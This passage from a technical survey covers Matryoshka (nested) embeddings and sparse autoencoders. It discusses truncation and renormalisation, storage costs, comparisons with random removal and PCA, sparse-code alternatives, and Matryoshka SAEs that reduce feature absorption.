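OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* describes the two 2024 models as the company's newest. Other developers have since released truncatable models, and Nomic was among the first. The programmer Willison noted in *Adaptive Retrieval with Matryoshka Embeddings* that Nomic Embed v1.5 appeared two weeks after v1 and that users could shorten its vectors from 768 coordinates to as few as 64. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, released a new family on 30 September 2026. Its *Embed 5* lists Matryoshka representations and lower-precision outputs as ways to reduce the cost of storage and search.

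*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that maps text, images, audio and video into one space of 3,072 dimensions. Google trained it with separate losses on the first 768 coordinates, the first 1,536, and so on up to the full length. According to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model*, developers can request any length from 128 to 3,072, although Google recommends only 768, 1,536 and 3,072. A request for 128 coordinates returns only part of the first 768, and the loss does not reward putting the most useful coordinates first within that group.

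Google also makes EmbeddingGemma 2, a small open model that can run on a phone. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*) trained it at 128, 256, 512 and 768 coordinates and reported scores at all four. The table below lists these scores alongside OpenAI's and those for gemini-embedding-001, an older Google text model also trained with MRL. The benchmarks differ from row to row, so scores are comparable only within a row. A dash means that the model does not offer that length or that the sources here give no score for it.

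| Model | Benchmark | 3,072 | 1,536 | 768 | 512 | 256 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | English text | 64.6 | – | – | – | 62.0 | – |
| text-embedding-3-small | English text | – | 62.3 | – | 61.6 | – | – |
| gemini-embedding-001 | Multilingual text | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Code | – | – | 78.7 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Images (MIEB) | – | – | 60.2 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
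| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Images, video and documents (MMEB) | – | – | 59.0 | 58.4 | 56.2 | 45.6 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Sounds (MAEB) | – | – | 49.9 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 47.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Spoken queries (MSEB) | – | – | 69.5 | 69.2 | 66.8 | 56.7 |

The full-length score for gemini-embedding-001 comes from Shanbhogue and colleagues. The scores for shorter lengths come from Google's developer guide, *Embeddings*, and appear to be for the same benchmark. Truncating to 768 coordinates loses 0.3 points, so Google's claim in the guide that developers can truncate "without losing quality" is nearly true at that length, but truncating to 128 loses 5 points.

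EmbeddingGemma 2 also loses little at first. Cutting its vectors from 768 coordinates to 256 lowers its scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the benchmark. Halving them again to 128 lowers scores by more than the first cut did on all five benchmarks, and by about 10 points on two of them. Losses also vary widely by task, which the averages don't show. On the code benchmark, the cut from 768 to 512 lowers the average by only 1.5 points, but about two thirds of that drop comes from one of the twelve tasks, matching questions to database queries, where the score falls from 72.5 to 61.1. At 128 coordinates, multilingual retrieval on the MIEB image benchmark is 14.7 points below its full-length score, while judging the similarity of English texts shown as images is only 0.7 points below.

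Schechter Vera and colleagues write that even the 128-coordinate vectors beat every other model with under a billion parameters on the MIEB and MAEB benchmarks. This is correct for MIEB, where the best competitor scored 52.3. Their own results contradict it for MAEB, where jina-embeddings-v5-omni-nano, with 986 million parameters, scored 50.1 and the 128-coordinate vectors scored 47.3.

All these scores compare a model with shortened versions of itself or with different models. None includes the same model trained without the nested loss, so they cannot show how much of the accuracy at short lengths comes from MRL. Independent tests have since examined this.

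### Cutting, renormalising and reranking

A typical search system uses truncated embeddings as follows:

1. Compute the full vector for each document and keep its first $m$ coordinates.
2. Divide the shortened vector by its norm (its length in the geometric sense), so that the norm is 1 again.
3. Build a search index from the short vectors and keep the full ones in cheaper storage.
4. Cut and renormalise each query in the same way, and use the index to find a shortlist.
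5. Compare the full query with the full vectors on the shortlist and return the best matches.

*Matryoshka embeddings*, a set of notes on OpenAI's large model, describes a system that searches with 512 coordinates, collects eight times as many candidates as the user wants, and reranks them with all 3,072. For ten results, it reranks 80 documents. In a database of a million documents, a first pass that compared the query with every document would take 512 million multiplications, and reranking would add about 246,000. Comparing every document at full length would take 3.07 billion.

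The second step matters because many search systems compare vectors by their inner product. For vectors with a norm of 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them and is slightly faster to compute. Truncation shortens the vectors in the geometric sense too, so for a query $q$ and a document $d$ the inner product becomes

$$q_{1:m}^\top d_{1:m} = \|q_{1:m}\|\,\|d_{1:m}\|\cos\theta_m ,$$

where $\theta_m$ is the angle between the two prefixes. The query's norm is the same for every document and cannot change their order, but the document's norm can. Suppose one document has a cosine of 0.80 with the query and a prefix norm of 0.9, and another has a cosine of 0.95 and a prefix norm of 0.7. Without renormalisation, and leaving out the query's norm, they score 0.72 and 0.665, so the worse match comes first.

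Figures posted by users of OpenAI's models give an indication of the error caused by truncating a vector without renormalising it. On OpenAI's developer forum, one developer requested 1,024-coordinate and 3,072-coordinate vectors for the same text, then cut the longer one to 1,024 coordinates and renormalised it. Its inner product with the requested short vector was 0.999999, so the service evidently follows the same procedure. Another user posted matching coordinates from the short and long vectors of three texts. For each text, the long vector's coordinates equal the short vector's multiplied by a constant, which is the norm of the prefix before renormalisation. The three norms are 0.727, 0.731 and 0.728. An unnormalised prefix would therefore have an inner product of only about 0.53 with itself instead of 1, and a program that accepted matches above 0.8 would find none. The ranking would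 suffer much less, because the three norms differ by less than 1%.

Some systems do not require users to renormalise shortened vectors themselves. A database that computes cosine similarity already divides by the norms, and OpenAI's `dimensions` setting returns renormalised vectors. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 also renormalises shortened vectors automatically, but users of gemini-embedding-001 have to do it themselves.

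Renormalising restores the scale of the similarities but not the information in the missing coordinates. A third user in the forum thread compared similarities before and after truncation on a collection of code comments. Even with renormalisation, they typically changed by almost 0.02 at 1,024 coordinates and by about 0.05 at 256, enough to change which documents ranked highest. The user considered keeping the short vectors as a filter and then reading the full ones from disk, as in the last step of the procedure.

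### Storage for 100 million vectors

A 32-bit number takes up 4 bytes, so a vector with 3,072 coordinates takes 12,288 bytes. A collection of 100 million such vectors needs

$$10^8 \times 3{,}072 \times 4 = 1.23\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 1.23 terabytes. At 256 coordinates it needs 102 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server.

Some databases also limit the number of coordinates per vector. Microsoft's SQL databases accepted at most 1,998, so some customers thought they could not use text-embedding-3-large. *Embedding models and dimensions* (2024), by a Microsoft product manager for these databases, recommended cutting the model's vectors to 1,024 coordinates, which he considered almost as good as the full length for a third of the space.

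Quantisation saves space by storing each coordinate less precisely. Scalar quantisation divides the range of values into, for instance, 256 levels and stores each coordinate's level number in 8 bits. Binary quantisation keeps only the sign of each coordinate, as one bit, and compares two vectors by counting the bits on which they agree. Truncation reduces the number of coordinates and quantisation reduces the bits used for each, so the savings multiply. The table gives the storage for 100 million vectors in gigabytes, excluding the extra space for a search index.

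| Coordinates | 32 bits each | 8 bits each | 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1,229 | 307 | 38.4 |
| 1,024 | 410 | 102 | 12.8 |
| 768 | 307 | 77 | 9.6 |
| 256 | 102 | 26 | 3.2 |

Systems that use both truncation and quantisation truncate first. Renormalising between the two steps does not affect binary quantisation, because dividing by a positive number does not change any signs. It does affect scalar quantisation with a fixed range, because unnormalised prefixes have smaller values and would use only some of the levels.

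Cutting a 3,072-coordinate vector to 256 coordinates at full precision saves as much space as cutting it to 1,024 at 8 bits. *Adaptive retrieval*, from the PostgreSQL search extension pgvecto.rs, compares several options on a million vectors from OpenAI's large model. It reports a search accuracy of about 85% with 1,024 coordinates, about 65% with 256, and about 80% with a binary index. If the binary index covered all 3,072 coordinates, as the setup suggests, it used 384 bytes per vector, while the 256-coordinate version used 1,024 and was much less accurate. If so, truncation was the worse way to save space in that test, which covered only one model. The forum software Discourse also relies mainly on quantisation. A reply in *Gemini embedding setting not passing output_dimensionality?* advises site owners to keep a model's native length unless they turn on a separate Matryoshka option.

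Reranking limits the saving because the system still needs the full vectors. A separate 102-gigabyte index of prefixes adds about 8% to the full collection's 1.23 terabytes, but only the small index has to be in fast memory. Schechter Vera and colleagues also quantise the weights of the embedding network, which makes the model smaller but leaves the vectors the same size.

### Why search scores cannot identify coordinates

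A prefix of a few hundred coordinates keeps enough information for many searches. MRL does not involve sorting the coordinates by relevance, although one participant in the forum thread on OpenAI's models assumed that they were already sorted this way. It also does not involve measuring the importance of each coordinate after training and rearranging them, which another participant guessed OpenAI had done.

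The coordinates posted in that thread do fit a coarse order. In all three texts, the first 1,024 coordinates, a third of the vector, hold about 53% of the squared norm, so their squares are on average a little more than twice as large as those of the rest. This total doesn't show whether there is any order within the first 1,024.

According to the published training method for EmbeddingGemma 2, Schechter Vera and colleagues used a contrastive loss and a regulariser that spreads the embeddings out in the last stage of training, each at several prefix lengths. These lengths divide the 768 coordinates into groups of 128, 128, 256 and 256. The loss and the regulariser depend only on inner products between embeddings, so rotating the coordinates within a group changes neither. This leaves free 81,536 of the 294,528 independent angles of a rotation in 768 dimensions, or 28%. The same calculation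 for Gemini Embedding 2, with groups of 768, 768 and 1,536, leaves 37% of the angles free.

Unlike ResNet50, EmbeddingGemma 2 can produce any rotation of its own embedding, because its last layer before normalisation is linear and the rotation can be included exactly in that layer's weights. Two copies of the model could therefore have entirely different coordinates within each group and still give the same cosine for every pair of inputs at all four trained lengths. Both copies would get the same score on any search benchmark that ranks by cosine at those lengths.

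The regulariser even works against ordering directions by variance. It penalises the average squared inner product between the embeddings of different inputs. For vectors with a norm of 1, this average is smallest when the embeddings spread equally in all directions, so that every direction has the same variance.

An earlier stage of training tied each coordinate to a fixed target. Schechter Vera and colleagues first trained the model to copy Gemini Embedding 2's vectors, cut to their first 768 coordinates, by minimising the squared distance. A rotated copy would have a higher loss, so at this stage the small model's axes had to match the large model's. However, Gemini Embedding 2's own loss treats those 768 coordinates as a single group and does not fix the axes within it. The last stage of the small model's training dropped the copying loss. If the two models still have similar axes, the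 earlier copying is enough to explain the similarity, and the axes need not mean anything.

Maps of the embeddings have the same limitation. Aniket Rege, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, writes in *What do these scary sounding words mean?* that nobody knows for sure why MRL works. He hypothesizes that it learns a chain of nested subspaces, from coarse to fine. He cites Nomic's maps of its own embeddings, in which the data have much the same structure at 128 coordinates as at 768, apart from a rotation of the map. The maps use t-SNE, which places points according to the distances between embeddings. Matching maps therefore suggest that the prefix preserves which texts are close together, as search requires, but the maps would look the same if the embeddings were rotated within the groups of coordinates.

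Binary quantisation is an exception, because it depends on the axes. The earlier vectors $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ have a cosine of 0.8, and their signs agree in both coordinates. After a rotation by 45° they become $(3,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(3,1)/\sqrt2$, and the cosine is still 0.8 but the signs agree in only one coordinate. A binary index can therefore perform differently on two models that give identical cosines for every pair of texts. Even so, good binary search requires only that nearby texts share most of their signs, which is possible without any coordinate representing a recognisable concept.

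## Tests of what Matryoshka training adds to an embedding, 2024 to 2026

A short prefix of an embedding may work well because the nested objective moved the most useful information to the front, or because the full vector is so long that almost any few hundred of its coordinates would be enough. Truncating embeddings trained without that objective in the same way helps distinguish these explanations.

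### Removing half the coordinates at random

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six ordinary text encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They removed randomly chosen coordinates, using ten different selections, and measured how much of the full-length score remained. They also tried PCA, keeping half as many principal components as there were coordinates. The table gives the percentage of the score that remained after halving the embedding's length.

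| Encoder | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, PCA | Classification, random half | Classification, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

When Takeshita and colleagues removed a random half of an embedding's coordinates, performance fell by less than 6% in every case except Contriever's retrieval, where it fell by 12.7%. Removing the last coordinates instead gave much the same results. The first half of an ordinary embedding is therefore no better than any other half, and these encoders tolerate truncation even though their coordinates are in no particular order. E5-Mistral kept 90% of its performance after losing 90% of its coordinates, though it still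 had about 410 left.

They tested whether the cause was a known inefficiency, such as coordinates that duplicate one another or embeddings that crowd into a narrow cone. Contrastive training reduced both in a T5 encoder, but the encoder still kept the same share of its performance when its embeddings were halved. They then removed one coordinate at a time and found that the average score often rose slightly. In E5-large, this happened for 430 of the 1,024 coordinates on the classification tasks. They suggest that random removal barely lowers performance because it removes harmful coordinates along with helpful ones.

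Chance could explain much of this pattern. Removing any single coordinate changed E5-large's average classification score by less than 0.001. In MPNet, more than 20% of the coordinates lowered the score on five of the thirteen retrieval datasets. If every coordinate had an independent 40% chance of lowering the score on each dataset, 22% would do so on exactly five.

A simpler explanation is that a long vector gives more precision than most rankings need. Suppose that two embeddings have a cosine of $c$, and that their $d$ coordinates behave like independent draws from a bell curve. If a program keeps $m$ coordinates at random and renormalises, the typical error in the cosine is about

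$$(1-c^2)\sqrt{\frac1m-\frac1d}.$$

For $c=0.5$ and $d=1{,}024$, the error is 0.02 with 512 coordinates, 0.05 with 205, 0.09 with 64 and 0.19 with 16. Halving the vector does little harm here even though no coordinate duplicates another, which would explain why reducing duplication in T5 made no difference. For a vector of 3,072 coordinates, the formula gives errors of 0.019 at 1,024 coordinates and 0.045 at 256. A user of OpenAI's large model measured similar changes (almost 0.02 and about 0.05), although that model had nested training.

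Shortening does more harm on tasks that leave less room for error. Takeshita and colleagues also halved the last hidden state of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which have to choose the right next word many times in a row. Qwen's score on a multiple-choice exam fell only from 72% to 71% and Llama's from 68% to 58%, but both models fell from about 76% to under 5% on mathematical word problems. Among embedding tasks, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found classification the most robust to shortening, followed by clustering, while retrieval and sentence similarity were more sensitive. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), the encoder gte-Qwen2's scores stayed nearly flat down to 256 dimensions on everything except retrieval, where they had already dropped at 1,024. Retrieval has to put close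 competitors in the right order, which leaves less room for error than sorting texts into a few groups, as a classifier does.

### Encoders trained with and without the nested loss

The 2025 experiments included Matryoshka models in only one preliminary comparison. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of encoders, one in each pair with the nested loss and one without, based on two sizes of BERT, two sizes of RoBERTa, and T5. The ordinary encoders were competitive and often better until about 80% of the coordinates had been cut, after which the Matryoshka encoders did better. Encoders like these typically produce vectors of 768 or 1,024 coordinates, so the change comes when roughly 150 to 200 remain. Among eight public encoders, those with nested training did not tolerate truncation consistently better or worse than those without.

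The advantage of Matryoshka training can be small even at short lengths. *Matryoshka Embeddings*, a page in the Sentence Transformers library's documentation, compares two models whose embeddings were cut to 8.3% of their full length. The Matryoshka model kept 98.4% of its performance, and the ordinary model kept 96.5%.

The shortest length that Google recommends for Gemini Embedding 2 is 768 of its 3,072 coordinates, a 75% cut. If large models behave like the five pairs, an ordinary embedding would have kept about as much of its performance after that cut.

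### PCA after training

PCA can shorten any embedding without retraining the model. *MIC* describes truncation as a projection onto the first $m$ axes, and PCA likewise projects onto the top $m$ principal directions of a sample of embeddings.

In the tests on ordinary encoders, PCA beat random halving on classification in all six cases but on retrieval in only four. Takeshita and colleagues fitted PCA to 20,000 sentences from a language-inference dataset, which may be too different from the documents in the retrieval tests.

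Castillo (2026), in *Honey, I shrunk the embeddings*, compared PCA with truncation on eight retrieval datasets, using two Matryoshka models (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Alibaba's qwen3-embedding-8b) and one model without nested training (OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002). The table gives the percentage of full-length retrieval quality that each method kept.

| Coordinates | 3-small, cut | 3-small, PCA | qwen3, cut | qwen3, PCA | ada-002, cut | ada-002, PCA |
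|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 98 | 96 | 99 |
| 256 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 89 | 96 |
| 128 | 86 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 83 | 89 |
| 64 | 71 | 82 | 83 | 84 | 66 | 78 |
| 32 | 46 | 65 | 68 | 71 | 41 | 59 |

Truncation slightly outperformed PCA at 512 coordinates on both Matryoshka models, but PCA matched or beat it at 256 and below. PCA also worked well on ada-002, so its success does not depend on nested training. Truncating ada-002 to 128 coordinates kept 83% of its quality, only three points less than the newer model kept.

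PCA's large lead on text-embedding-3-small at 32 and 64 coordinates may arise because the model's shortest trained length is longer than 64, though OpenAI has not published the trained lengths. In that case, both cuts fall inside a group of coordinates that the loss leaves free to rotate. PCA puts such a group in order, whereas truncation keeps an arbitrary part of it. The Qwen models fit this explanation. *To MRL or not to MRL* gives 32 as the shortest trained length for two smaller models in the family, and PCA leads by only three points on the 8b model at that length.

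The data used to fit PCA can matter. Castillo fitted it to the same documents that he then searched, and in a separate test a sample of 1,000 documents was nearly as good as all 57,000. For text-embedding-3-small, fitting PCA once to 100,000 general web passages worked as well as fitting it to the searched documents, from 512 coordinates down to 64. But on the Qwen model at 32 coordinates, PCA fitted to the web passages kept 56% of the quality, compared with 68% for truncation. *Comparing PCA and MRL for static models* also favours nested training, for models that look up a fixed vector for each word or word piece instead of computing one from context.

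PCA ranks the directions of an embedding by variance, while a nested retrieval loss ranks them by how much they help match queries with documents. Suppose one direction encodes a text's style, with a variance of 9, and another encodes its topic, with a variance of 1. A query shares its topic, but not its style, with the document that answers it. The nested loss therefore puts topic first, while PCA puts style first, even though a search using only the style coordinate does no better than chance.

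In a trained embedding, the two orders can coincide. The theorem of Varıcı and colleagues concerns functions $\varphi_j$, each with a variance of 1, that the best encoder computes from its input. Let $s_j$ be the correlation between the values of $\varphi_j$ on the two members of a matching pair. If one encoder serves both members, the squared-error contrastive loss is lowest when, apart from a rotation, its outputs are

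$$z_j(x)=\sqrt{s_j}\,\varphi_j(x), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(z_j)=s_j .$$

The variance of each direction then equals its usefulness for matching, and PCA recovers the order that training with a loss at every prefix length would have produced. Contrastive training has shrunk the style direction to almost nothing. The result assumes that the encoder is flexible enough to reach the optimum, that the strengths $s_j$ differ, and that similarity is a plain inner product. Commercial models mostly use cosine similarity and a different contrastive loss, and some add a regulariser that evens out the variances, so in practice PCA's order can differ from the order of usefulness.

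### Sparse codes in place of prefixes

A prefix forces every input to use the same few coordinates. The Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR) of Wen and colleagues lets each input use its own:

1. Compute an embedding with a finished model, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Pass it through a one-layer encoder with four times as many latents as the embedding has coordinates (8,192 for ResNet50).
3. Keep only the $k$ largest activations.
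4. Store the $k$ values and their positions, and compare two inputs by multiplying the values of the latents that they share.

The method uses a TopK sparse autoencoder. Its training loss combines the reconstruction error from $k$ latents, an eighth of the error from $4k$ latents, a term that revives latents that never activate, and a contrastive loss on the sparse codes. With $k=8$ there are about $5\times10^{26}$ possible sets of active latents, so which latents are active also carries information.

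On ImageNet, with the same ResNet50 as Kusupati and colleagues, CSR reached 67.8% nearest-neighbour accuracy with eight active latents, compared with 62.2% for an eight-coordinate Matryoshka prefix. With 32 latents or coordinates, CSR reached 70.2% and Matryoshka 69.5%. A sparse autoencoder without the contrastive loss reached 67.1% at eight, so most of the gain came from sparsity. With a trained classifier, CSR led up to 64 active latents and was slightly behind at 128 and above. Wen and colleagues write that nested training loses about 5% of accuracy at full length, but the loss in their ImageNet tables is at most about 0.2 points.

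Comparing eight active latents with eight coordinates favours the sparse code, which also has to store each latent's position. If each position takes 32 bits, as each value does, eight latents need as much space as 16 coordinates, and CSR's nearest-neighbour advantage disappears. CSR scores 67.8% with eight latents, against 67.9% for a Matryoshka prefix of 16 coordinates, and 70.2% with 32 latents, the same as a prefix of 64. But a position among 8,192 latents fits into 16 bits. Eight latents then take the space of 12 coordinates, where the Matryoshka model scored 65.9%, so CSR keeps a lead of about two points.

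For text, Wen and colleagues compared CSR on one strong embedding model with Matryoshka versions of other models, so the results reflect the quality of the models as well as the methods. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by training every method on the same model, E5-Mistral, and the same data. It also introduced a successor to CSR, called CSRv2, to address latents that never activate, which make up more than 80% of the total when $k=2$. Training starts with 64 active latents and gradually reduces the number to the target. CSRv2 also takes its matching pairs from labelled data and retrains the whole model, as Matryoshka training does. The scores below are averages over six kinds of text task. The times are for searching a million entries, relative to CSRv2 with two active latents.

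| Active coordinates or latents | Matryoshka | CSR | CSRv2 | Time, Matryoshka | Time, CSRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 302 | 201 |
| 64 | 61.9 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 17.3 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 44.3 | 58.4 | 6.2 | 1.0 |

CSRv2 with two latents scores higher than a Matryoshka prefix of 16 coordinates, an advantage too large to be explained by storage, and searches almost eight times as fast. The original CSR's gains came from tasks other than retrieval. On retrieval, it scored 34.8 with 16 latents, compared with 34.3 for a Matryoshka prefix of 16 coordinates, and it scored slightly lower than Matryoshka at sizes four and two. CSRv2 scored 43.4 on retrieval with 16 latents.

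Like Bertens's autoencoder, CSR ranks the latents separately for each input, so its codes have an adjustable length but its dictionary has no order. Wen and colleagues cite a theorem that non-negative contrastive learning has a unique solution under mild conditions, but that solution can be unique only up to reordering of the latents. The theorem also covers only the contrastive loss, not its combination with reconstruction and TopK.

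### Adding terms to the nested loss

Other researchers have kept the prefixes and tried to improve them. Phung, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MIPIC*, add two kinds of terms to the usual nested loss, both at several layers of the network. Alignment terms train each prefix to preserve relations found in the full vector, namely which words of the input matter most and how similar those words are to one another. Chaining terms link the layers, training a short prefix at an early layer to predict a longer prefix at a later one. The total loss is

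$$\alpha L_{\text{MRL}} + (1-\alpha)\,(L_{\text{align}} + L_{\text{chain}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

The main tests use 14 datasets for classification, sentence similarity and inference. The table shows average scores with BERT, including those of a baseline trained with SimCSE, a standard contrastive method without nesting. The averages mix accuracies with correlations, so they allow only rough comparisons.

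| Coordinates | No nesting (SimCSE) | Matryoshka | MIPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 61.5 |
| 32 | 56.2 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| 64 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
| 256 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| 768 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 71.8 |

MIPIC's gain over ordinary Matryoshka training shrinks from 4.7 points at 16 coordinates to 2.6 at 64 and 1.1 at full length. On two of the datasets, removing the alignment terms reduced performance at 16 coordinates more than removing the chaining terms did. Each training step takes about 2.6 times as long, but the finished model runs at the same speed.

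The extra loss terms make prefixes more useful without giving single coordinates a fixed meaning. The term that compares similarities between words does not change under rotation, and the others pass each prefix through learned matrices that can absorb a rotation. Coordinates within a group can therefore be rotated as freely as under the ordinary contrastive loss.

Other work changes the training schedule, the regulariser or the loss. In *SMEC*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the lengths one after another to make the gradients less noisy, and learned which coordinates to keep instead of always cutting from the end. Zhou and Bach, in *Spread-Out Regularization in Matryoshka Text Embeddings*, found that penalising similarity between different inputs raised full-length retrieval scores by up to 2.3 points but changed scores on other tasks much less. In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Hanley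 and Durumeric (2025) modified the contrastive loss to assign the levels of a news-similarity hierarchy to different ranges of coordinates.

### How much of the loss nested training prevents

The SimCSE column also gives an estimate of what ordinary Matryoshka training contributes. When the vectors are cut from 768 coordinates to 64, the SimCSE encoder loses 9.4 points and the Matryoshka encoder loses 5.0. At 16 coordinates, the losses are 20.9 and 14.0 points. Nesting thus prevents about half of the loss at 64 coordinates and a third at 16. At 256 it can prevent little, since the SimCSE encoder still has 97% of its full score. The two encoders may differ in more than nesting, but their nearly equal scores at full length suggest that any other differences matter little.

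Matryoshka training orders the coordinates by usefulness. In ordinary encoders the first coordinates are no more useful than the rest, but *To MRL or not to MRL* found that the early coordinates of Matryoshka models vary more than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that they hold more information. The shuffled and reversed controls in *Peeling the Matryoshka* support this, at least for how well prefixes match a hierarchy of concepts. However, a contrastive loss applied at a few prefix lengths orders only groups of coordinates, not the coordinates within each group. Ordinary embeddings can also lose half or more of their coordinates without much damage, so anyone who keeps several hundred coordinates is relying mainly on the length of the original vector rather than on Matryoshka training.

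## Nested objectives reach sparse autoencoders, 2024 to 2025

Developers train embedding models on prefixes of the embedding vector so that users can shorten it, but researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on prefixes of the dictionary usually keep the whole dictionary. They use the prefix losses to change what the early latents represent.

Three groups applied nested objectives to sparse autoencoders at about the same time. Noa Nabeshima and a team led by Bart Bussmann each released a version in December 2024, both under the name Matryoshka SAEs. Nabeshima's version drew on both nested dropout and Matryoshka representation learning. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) describes a third version, developed independently. Bussmann and Nabeshima were later joint first authors of the 2025 paper on Matryoshka SAEs.

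### Protecting general latents from absorption

The main target was feature absorption, in which a general latent stops activating on inputs that a more specific latent covers. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the closest matching latent did not activate on "Lily", because a new latent for that name also supplied the female direction. A reader of the activations could no longer tell that the model treats Lily as a female name.

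A prefix loss penalizes such a gap. If a prefix ends after the general latent but before the Lily latent, it has to reconstruct "Lily" without the specific latent, so the error is large when the general latent does not activate on that word. In a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents, the general latent still covered all the female words, although the dictionary also had separate latents for Lily and Sue.

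This protection works only if some prefix contains one of the two latents but not the other, a condition that corresponds to full support in nested dropout. If both latents are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, and the objective penalizes absorption no more than an ordinary SAE's does. Separating every pair would require each group to contain a single latent.

### The objective

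Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of trained prefix lengths. For an activation vector $x$, a Matryoshka SAE minimises

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\|x-b-\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$, $d_i$ and $b$ are the activations, atoms and bias, as before. The last term is an auxiliary loss that revives latents that have stopped activating. All prefixes share one encoder and one decoder, much as in MRL-E.

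For their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They used five fixed prefix lengths (2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536) and weighted their losses equally. The extra losses increased training time by about half.

BatchTopK chooses the active latents once from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses the chosen latents that fall within it. Early latents make up a large share of the active latents because they help to reduce every loss. In another Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 latents and an average of 32 active per input, the first 2,304 latents, a sixteenth of the dictionary, accounted for 22 of the 32.

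Nabeshima's version instead used, at each training step, the full dictionary and nine prefixes with lengths sampled from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes. Including the full dictionary every time solves the starvation problem that Rippel and colleagues had addressed with unit sweeping. With the exponent of 0.5 that Bussmann and colleagues list for their toy experiment, the nine sampled prefixes alone would reach the middle of a 25,000-latent dictionary in only about 2% of training steps.

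Nabeshima's first version also re-sorted the latents at every step, moving those that contributed most to the reconstruction to the front. Nabeshima later doubted that this helped. Training without re-sorting gave slightly better reconstructions, and the latents looked reasonable on a quick inspection.

The usual auxiliary loss trains inactive latents to reduce the error that the full dictionary leaves. But an inactive latent among the first 128, for example, could help reduce the much larger error that those 128 leave on their own. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) therefore computes a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, and reports better results than with the usual loss, especially when few latents are active.

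### The order now costs some accuracy

Ordering the code reduces performance more in SAEs than it did in linear autoencoders or ResNet50. With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions explained 70% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues expected some loss in reconstruction quality, because absorption frees active latents to describe something else. On the model trained on children's stories, Nabeshima's Matryoshka SAEs often reconstructed only about as well as ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size.

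The loss in reconstruction quality looks smaller when measured by its effect on the language model. Bussmann and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The two kinds of SAE performed comparably, especially when many latents were active. Squared error weights all directions in activation space equally, but the model may depend on some much more than others.

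In return, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test with 40 active latents, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Switching off its latents for one concept also had less effect on other concepts. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka scores improved or held steady on almost all measures, while those of other designs often fell.

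However, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on small models that play chess and Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for. They did slightly worse when many latents were active.

### Prefixes compared with separate dictionaries

A prefix of a Matryoshka embedding is often as good as an embedding trained separately at that length. Bussmann and colleagues tested whether this is also true of dictionaries. For each of the five prefixes of the Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, they trained an ordinary SAE of the same length and with the same average number of active latents as that prefix. The separate SAEs explained more variance. The difference in how well Gemma predicted text shrank as the prefixes became longer.

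Peter and Søgaard reached a different result. They did want dictionaries that users could shorten, because a smaller dictionary takes less computation to run, and they compared two ways of getting them. One was a Matryoshka SAE with prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. The other required no nested training:

1. Train an ordinary TopK SAE.
2. Measure each latent's average squared activation.
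3. Sort the latents from largest to smallest.
4. Keep as many as needed from the front of the list, and reduce the number of active latents in proportion.

Pruning works because the latents differ greatly in importance. In the middle of the ranking, average squared activation fell roughly as a power of the rank, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27. If an exponent of −1.1 held for a whole dictionary of 65,536 latents, the top quarter would account for 93% of the total squared activation.

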